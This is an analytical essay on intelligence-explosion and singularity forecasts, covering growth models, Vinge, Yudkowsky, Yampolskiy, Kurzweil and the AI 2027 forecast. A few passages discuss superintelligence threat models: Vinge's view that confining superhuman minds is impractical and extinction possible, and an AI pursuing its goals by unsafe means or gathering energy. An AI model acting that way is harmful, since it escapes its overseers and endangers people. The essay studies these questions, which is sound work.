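This is the general growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate r from past data, because when A and R both grow at steady rates, A^(−β)·R^λ must stay constant, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

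Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. This gives an r of about 5 for transistors, even though ideas were getting harder to find throughout the period.

This affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, p is 2. Bostrom inferred the fall in recalcitrance from Moore's law, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort to sustain. Thorstad is right that sustaining it took far more effort over time, but the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance has been rising therefore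 depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

### Two examples, and a shortage of computing power

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the modelled efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and p is 0.8. Each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, even though AI still does all the research.

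In both examples the supply of chips is fixed, but the chips are needed only to run the AI researchers. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments. Let E be a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, and let α be the weight of the researchers' own work in the total:

R = (K·A)^α · E^(1−α)

Now p = 1 + α·λ − β, and growth is explosive only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is 0.5, r has to be above 2, so growth in the example with r = 1.5 is no longer explosive.

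| Case | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| β = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20.2 years |
| β = 0.4, with fixed computing power for experiments | 1.5 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9 years |

If researchers can't substitute their own work for experiments at all, an explosion is less likely. Once experiments are the scarce input, extra AI researchers add nothing, and the exponent falls back to 1 − β whatever r is. But a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips, so E need not be fixed.

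The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers is also disputed. A commenter on *rebooting the singularity* objected that copies of one AI system all have the same blind spots, whereas human colleagues bring different ideas and training. The post's writer replied that copies of Ava, an imagined talented researcher, could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hired more people would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a couple of extra Avas would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

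How well research can be divided among many workers matters even without this problem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI, in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

The equation also leaves out increases in the AI systems' intelligence, which were central for Good. Ord notes that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers, each only as good as a human one. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

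### The time each round takes

Bellina and colleagues found that the infinity in the population equation disappears if the population grows in steps. Ord applies the same idea to AI, where each step can take months because a system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of a step the generation time.

In a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computing speed doubles after two years of work. If AI systems do the work, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

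Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the times the steps take add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to get bigger, since adding one unit per step is enough if the steps shorten fast enough. But if every step takes at least a day, only finitely many fit in before any date, and capability stays finite however large the gains are.

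He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but these probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Better training methods take months, and new ways of making chips can take decades.

Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will grow in four phases. It first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. AI then shortens the rounds, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off. People living through this would probably call it an intelligence explosion, but it contains no finite-time singularity.

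### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues collected the growth rates needed to estimate r. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from a factor of 2.5 a year for the basic training of the largest models to a factor of 10 a year for all stages of building a model. As for research effort, the staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3.

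Because these are multiples, the ratio has to use their logarithms. Combining the slowest growth in efficiency with the fastest growth in effort gives an r of about 0.8, while combining the fastest growth in efficiency with the slowest growth in effort gives about 3.3. This range includes the threshold of 1. The range is also rough, because the staff figures include people who do no research and there are no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that help with research.

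An r above 1 would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either, because the threshold rises when research depends on experiments. By one estimate, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. That makes a bottleneck plausible, but it doesn't show to what extent better researchers could manage with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

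They avoid some of these gaps by using a more general test. They multiply three numbers: how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency, and r. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power don't grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

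To quantify the test, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own.

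So the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, but it could still have a large effect. In their model, if people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − s). At 0.6, efficiency would eventually grow 2.5 times as fast as without the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues call the 9 per cent figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and coding is only part of AI research. They find ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

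If an intelligence explosion does start, it may be short or narrow. AI is likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, after which progress depends on parts of the work that AI may not have improved. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other jobs, which is Chalmers's correlation obstacle in an economic model.

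### Which versions can be tested

The claim that acceleration is self-sustaining is about how strong the feedback loop is now, and people can test it. AI companies could help most by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

That share would not be enough on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes greater use of AI in research from a sustained process in which each round of improvements makes further improvement easier. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly requires a system to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and for this to continue over a sequence of systems. A company in which AI writes nearly all the code could still fail that test if each new model were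 harder to improve than the last.

Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the curve, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth in one stretch. No measurement over a limited period can therefore confirm or rule out growth to infinity. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after could still belong to a curve that grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. Ord still counts a loop strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that companies also report their generation times.

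The choice of measure can also produce a false alarm. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ord points out that a model's time horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

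Chalmers's version is hard to refute because it could take centuries to come true, and a failure caused by a defeater wouldn't count against it. His third premise is easier to refute. It would be false if machines more intelligent than any person existed for several decades, and people and machines worked hard throughout to improve them with ample resources, but nothing far more intelligent appeared.

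## Vinge's claim that the future after superintelligence cannot be predicted

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument about what happens after machines become more intelligent than people, but thought people could foresee very little of what would follow. He made his case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It opens by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended".

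### Four routes and a 25-year window

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent on their own. A large network could "wake up" together with its users. The link between people and computers could become close enough for the users to count as superhuman. Biologists could improve the human intellect. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his timing mainly on that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year promises for thirty years. Vinge gave specific dates to avoid the same ambiguity, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

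Vinge gave clear dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence but was less clear about what would count as it. In 1993, he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If test scores were the criterion, the third route had produced superhuman intelligence twelve years before his window opened. He obviously meant something more than that, but he gave no threshold, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether superhuman intelligence had arrived.

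He also described the signs that should come first. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work and lasting technological unemployment finally arrived. New ideas would also spread faster. Vinge thought the time a radical idea took to sink in had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. The last step might surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

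These signs are weak evidence, because ordinary automation and better communications would produce most of them even if superhuman intelligence never came. Vinge's description of what would happen without a singularity is more useful. He expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Chips kept improving long after that, so this sign of failure did not appear.

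### Where human models stop working

Vinge compared the coming change to the appearance of human beings. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. People can run such tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running these tests even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded".

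Speed alone doesn't justify Vinge's conclusion. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. A weakly superhuman mind would mostly do familiar things sooner, and forecasters can account for this by predicting earlier dates.

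Strong superhumanity is harder to account for in a forecast, because forecasters may lack the right concepts. Vinge imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Even a simple question, such as how many people will be alive, assumes that people are separate and stay separate. He thought the usual ideas of good and evil depend on the same assumption.

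Vinge said that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were the first to notice "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead, but now even a civilization spread over several planets seemed to lie beyond what they could predict.

### Whether the claim refutes itself

Vinge made many forecasts about the future after superhuman intelligence, which conflict with a strict reading of his claim that this future cannot be predicted. If nobody can foresee anything after that point, nobody can forecast abundance or extinction, or even say which is more likely. Yet Vinge expected an intelligence explosion. He thought that confining superhuman minds was impractical, that human extinction was possible, and that there would still be plenty of work for machines of about human intelligence. He also wrote that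 people could improve the outcome by choosing the initial conditions, which makes sense only if they have some idea where different conditions lead.

The claim that nobody can foresee anything past a certain point doesn't contradict itself, since it is about what forecasters can do today. But the argument for it depends on a prediction that the claim would rule out, that smarter minds will shape the future. This prediction is necessary because if those minds switched themselves off on the first day, life might go on much as before.

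Vinge defended a milder claim in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate about his idea. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 13 of the 34 people he invited commented, Vinge answered them, and a two-week discussion followed on a mailing list. In that discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge says only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson was mostly satisfied, and in another post, *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he remarked that Vinge still liked the word. Nine days later he complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that superhumans would bring big changes.

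The milder claim is consistent but hard to test. Any surprise would support it, and its defenders could attribute any successful forecast to the part of the future that people still understand.

People often compare themselves to insects living among humans to illustrate how little they would understand of a superintelligence. Hal Finney, one of the participants, replied that insects do predict people, as far as they need to. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and lice and fleas have lived off people very successfully. In the same way, people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. But insects acquired their instincts over many generations in which the ones that reacted wrongly died, and people have not gone through any such selection with superintelligence.

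Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that people who improve their own minds as technology advances will see further ahead, so the horizon will move with them and nobody will ever reach the singularity. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the singularity as a horizon, but he thought "horizon" was too mild a word for a change that could be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. If Lorrey is right, the loss of foresight has no single date, and only the arrival of superhuman minds can fall inside Vinge's window.

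### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses chess to answer Vinge's claim that the future after superintelligence can't be predicted. A weak player can't reliably predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, because that would take Kasparov's skill. But the weak player can predict that Kasparov will win.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any given position. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he expects the game to end in one of the many winning positions for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against that belief.

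Suppose a spectator has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 of his moves in a 40-move game is about one in 12 billion billion. The same spectator might be 90 per cent sure that Kasparov will win, and be right nine times out of ten.

Yudkowsky uses a variation to show that a strong player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from dice rolls. For every position, he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer. If a move looked unlikely, Kasparov probably made it because he saw something Yudkowsky missed, while the computer probably blundered. Yudkowsky expects different results because he knows that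 Kasparov chooses his moves to win and is good at it.

Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. According to its article of that name, people considering a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about the program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

But they have to know who is stronger. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won his 1996 match against IBM's chess program by 4–2. The program won the 1997 rematch by 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, an outline of computer chess history. Anyone who assumed in 1996 that the machine was the better player would have confidently predicted the wrong winner.

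A superintelligence is stronger than people by definition, but the world has no rule book like that of chess. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock over the board. Nobody has a complete list of the moves available to a superintelligence.

### Yampolskiy's proof

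Roman Yampolskiy turned the first half of the chess argument into a general proof. In *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
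3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 fails if the person has much more time than the machine. Someone with a chess program's code and enough paper and time could work out its next move by hand. If the program examines 200 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's speed, and the person manages one a second, each second of the program's computation would take the person over six years to reproduce. The person could predict every move correctly this way and still be a poor chess player. A second copy of the program would give the same answers much sooner. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the designers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs the same condition and a time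 limit.

This gap in the proof may not help much in practice. Anyone who runs a copy of a superintelligence to find out what it will do already has a superintelligence running. The copy would also need the same information the original will receive from the world, which nobody has in advance.

The proof is also about predicting every decision. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) makes this clearer by citing a version of the paper with a longer title, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". People might still predict most of the actions, or all the easy ones. For example, when a chess program has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance.

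He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the predictor's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. Kasparov and Mr. G are a counterexample, because a spectator too weak to tell them apart would be about equally surprised by either. Unpredictable behaviour also doesn't prove superior intelligence. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that a program less competent than people can still baffle them if it searches among options they find hard to handle.

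The proof doesn't cover outcomes. Yampolskiy says that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, did not know which moves their programs would make but could predict that the programs would try to win. His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever therefore needs a further argument. A strong chess program restricted to legal moves will make a legal move, even if nobody can predict which one. Whether anyone could place similar limits on a superintelligence is a separate question.

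### Unpredictable means, ends and dates

People can still forecast a result when only the means are unpredictable. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, because his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the way. This forecast doesn't cover side effects, such as whether the friend speeds past a school. That omission is serious for a superintelligence, because there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and Yampolskiy thinks the great majority are unsafe.

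People can't be confident about the result when they can't predict the goal. A friend who secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight could use the same knowledge of the city to make sure that he did. Greater intelligence makes the result easier to predict if people know the system's goal, but harder to predict if they don't, because the system can bring about more kinds of result.

Forecasts of abundance and extinction both depend on a superintelligence's goals. We can still predict what will happen if it has a certain goal, but an unconditional forecast also requires estimating how likely that goal is. Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence, then predicting the world that would best satisfy each set of values. This works only if the builders give the machine the values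 they intend.

A few predictions about a superintelligence don't require knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy, so a superintelligence would probably gather energy whatever its goal was. Well-tested science also rules some things out. For example, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

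The prediction horizon doesn't excuse a wrong forecast of when superhuman intelligence will first arrive, because that date depends largely on human research, with no smarter mind yet involved. If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's forecast will have been wrong. He didn't treat it as certain. In September 1998 he ranked a very sudden singularity as the most likely outcome, but he ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

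The dates of events after superintelligence arrives are much harder to forecast. Vinge asked what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two later, and said he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind. Physics still limits how early some events could happen. The nearest star beyond the sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so even a spacecraft designed by a superintelligence would take at least that many years to reach it, by clocks on Earth.

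## Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the curve behind AI 2027

Ray Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045, fifteen years after the end of Vinge's window. He published the calculation behind the date, so readers can check it. He also takes the prediction horizon less seriously than Vinge did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that in the 1980s he had found it hard to look beyond the arrival of superhuman machines, but that after twenty years of thought he felt able to.

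### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He sees two feedback loops in computing. People use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and as computers get better, people spend more on developing them.

He turns these loops into a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and N the amount people spend on computing. V is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, the total computing power in use. So

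dV/dt = c·N·V

If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does V's growth rate, c·N, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (The general formula he prints for this is wrong, because it simplifies to an exponent of t², but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

The data come from 49 machines, starting with the calculators of the 1890 American census. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year t, his curve is

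C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. As he acknowledges, C is finite on every date, so he is not predicting a finite-time singularity.

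### From a period to a date

A period of rapid change has no obvious start date, so Kurzweil sets one by the amount of computing power available. His calculation has five steps.

1. Matching a human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second. Simulations of small brain regions, scaled up to the whole brain, suggested 10^14 to 10^15, and he chose a higher figure to be cautious.
2. Ten billion human brains therefore amount to 10^26 calculations per second.
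3. By 2030 the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing.
4. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The computers people buy in one year will then match all human brains together.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. One year's computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at step 5, in 2045, because that step profoundly expands human intelligence, while step 4 only matches it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes his argument as a hardware extrapolation combined with a guess about how much computing it takes to disrupt society. He gives little support for that guess, and the 2025 essay *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that he never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

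The choice makes only a modest difference on his own figures. A million would bring the date forward to about 2040, and a trillion would put it back to about 2050. Kurzweil made a similar point in 2001, when he said even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his dates by only a few years. But the dates move so little only because his curve is so steep. Computing power per dollar has to double every five or six months to get from 10^17 to 10^26 between about 2031 and 2045. His 2001 formula was slower and reached about 10^26 in 2049.

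### Why an exponential curve has no special point

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But the position of the knee depends on how much of the curve someone draws.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that covers ten years, it ends at 1,024. It reaches an eighth of that height in year 7, and the curve seems to take off from there. On a chart that covers twenty years, the curve seems to take off in year 17, and year 7 looks flat, although the growth is the same. Because 2^(t+h) = 2^h × 2^t, moving h years along the curve is equivalent to rescaling the vertical axis. Someone at any point on the curve therefore sees slow growth behind and steep growth ahead.

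Exponential growth is also ordinary. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* notes that growing exponentially does not in itself make a quantity special.

Kurzweil's own parable of the lily pads shows where a date can come from. The pads on a lake double every few days. When they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed the fish. The disaster has a definite date, but that date depends on the size of the lake. The same pads would need one more doubling to cover a lake twice as big. The billionfold threshold sets the date of the singularity in the same way, but it can't be measured as a lake can.

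### Kelly's mirage and Modis's S-curves

The writer Kevin Kelly based an objection on this property of exponentials. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book The Technium, he argues that any exponential curve appears to rise steeply at its end, wherever the person drawing it stops. He concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer, and that people a thousand years from now will still think it is near.

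Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to happen, and both axes are logarithmic. The points fall along a straight line that stops about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it put the singularity at the present day. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin would have found a singularity in 1800 with the same method. This is plausible, because moving the present by two centuries makes no visible difference to events that happened millions of years ago, and Franklin would have filled in the recent end with events that seemed important to him. The lists of turning points that other writers used to date a singularity around 2030 have the same weakness.

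Kurzweil (2006) calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He says that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is an ordinary one, and that the chart was meant only to show that the pace had increased. He is right, but this also means that the chart does not support 2045 or any other date.

Kurzweil largely agrees with Kelly on the main point, accepting that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He replies that the same growth can have very different consequences at different levels. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the world changed. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing special can happen on an exponential curve. But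 the prediction then depends entirely on the level at which the consequences arrive, which can't be determined from the growth rate.

The physicist Theodore Modis denies that the growth will continue. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that nature contains no exponentials, only S-curves. The standard equation for an S-curve is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M)

where M is the ceiling. When x is 1 per cent of M, it grows at 99 per cent of the full exponential rate r, so the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Unlike an exponential, the S-curve has a special point, at half the ceiling, where growth stops speeding up.

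Kurzweil had already accepted in 2001 that each computing technology follows an S-curve. He thought a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did in turn. In his view, these successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He also calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat, far more than his threshold requires.

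Modis estimated that a quantity at the knee can grow only about another hundredfold. If the knee came in 2005, computing power per dollar has already exceeded that limit. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book, writes that a dollar bought about 12 million calculations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review, a 4,000-fold increase. This rules out Modis's limit for computing power per dollar, but not a higher one. Kurzweil has no guarantee that the next technology will arrive in time, and a delay would make his date later.

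### What Kurzweil kept in 2024

The 2045 date should already have been moved later. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that $1,000 was supposed to buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, but by Kurzweil's own data it bought about a hundredth of that.

His forecasts gained some independent support a few years after the book. The same essay cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who calculated in 2011 that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time had fallen from about 16 months to 12. Extrapolating that acceleration gives 10^35 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, the same total as Kurzweil's. But the price of computing did not keep falling as his curve required.

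In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview about his new book, Kurzweil said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 135 billion now. He called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line means exponential growth, whereas his older curve bent upwards. His two figures imply a doubling about every 19 months over 84 years. At that rate, $1,000 will not buy 10^26 calculations per second, the threshold he used in 2005 to get 2045, until around 2084. The choice of threshold also matters more on the slower curve, where changing it by a factor of a thousand moves the date by more than 15 years.

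Kurzweil told the interviewer he was sticking with 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for human-level AI, but his description of the singularity had changed. In 2024 he described it as a link between the brain and computers in the cloud that lets people think with both. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) quotes a prediction from his new book that human intelligence will expand "millions-fold" some time in the 2040s. The blogger Daniel S. Smith compares this with a 2005 definition that used a factor of trillions. These factors, and the billion in the original calculation, do not all measure the same thing, but Kurzweil kept the same date each time the threshold changed.

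According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the new book also avoids numerical forecasts of computing power. Another review, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil* (2024), finds it much less technical than the 2005 book. The new version is still specific enough to be proved wrong, because Kurzweil expects people to have brain-computer connections with at least a few million channels by 2045.

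His earlier record suggests that he tends to predict developments too early. In 2012, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 predictions he had made in 1999 for the following ten years. They judged 42 per cent true, 46 per cent false and the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 predictions about 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. Many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020.

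### A curve that reaches infinity in 40 months

A forecast published in 2025 did use a curve with a special point. *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers during 2027. The group also published a model of when that would happen. One version of the model extrapolates METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

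If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so this is a finite-time singularity. It is equivalent to the general growth equation with an exponent p of about 1.15. The table compares it with an exponential that starts at the same speed.

| Months from the start | Growth if every doubling takes 4 months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
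|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | infinite |

Kurzweil's date depends on his threshold, but on this curve the threshold hardly matters. Superhuman programming arrives after 26 months if it requires a thousandfold increase in the time horizon, and after 35 months if it requires a millionfold increase. The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends on how long the first doubling takes and on the 10 per cent reduction in each later doubling time, not on the starting point. Time horizons of one minute and one day both become infinite in 40 months. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, they become infinite in 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, they never become infinite.

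An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population because, as Ord pointed out, it requires only perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. The forecasters argued that later doublings should be easier, since a system with the skills for a month-long project needs few new ones for a two-month project. That argument supports expecting some acceleration, but not any particular percentage.

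### The critique and the revisions

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). It argued that the case for the accelerating curve was conceptually weak and that the model's "exponential" option was not really exponential. It also objected that the forecasters had published graphs that lacked justification, and that a more complicated second version of the model was worse than the simple one. The model had only about 300 lines of code, which titotal did not consider a fault in itself.

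In *The practical value of flawed models*, a forecaster who had experimented with the code reports setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but did not find all the problems that titotal did.

titotal acknowledged that the forecasters were open to criticism, and one of them, Eli Lifland, checked the critique for errors before it appeared. Lifland had already released a revised model on 8 June, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but left most unanswered. In their defence, the forecasters said they had wanted to justify their dates in the limited time they had. They thought it better to publish a flawed model than to keep their reasoning private, since others could then criticise it and build on it.

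*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. For this curve, though, strictness seems reasonable, because the date when it reaches infinity depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which can only be estimated from past data. A rough check is inconclusive. If a doubling now takes 4 months and each has taken 10 per cent less time than the one before, the previous ten took 7.5 months each on average, close to the roughly 7 months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. But the curve also implies that the first of those ten took more than 11 months and the last about 4.4, which an average can't confirm.

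In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, revised their estimates again in April 2026 and put the doubling time of the time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

### What METR has measured

In METR's figures, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate has grown very fast. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

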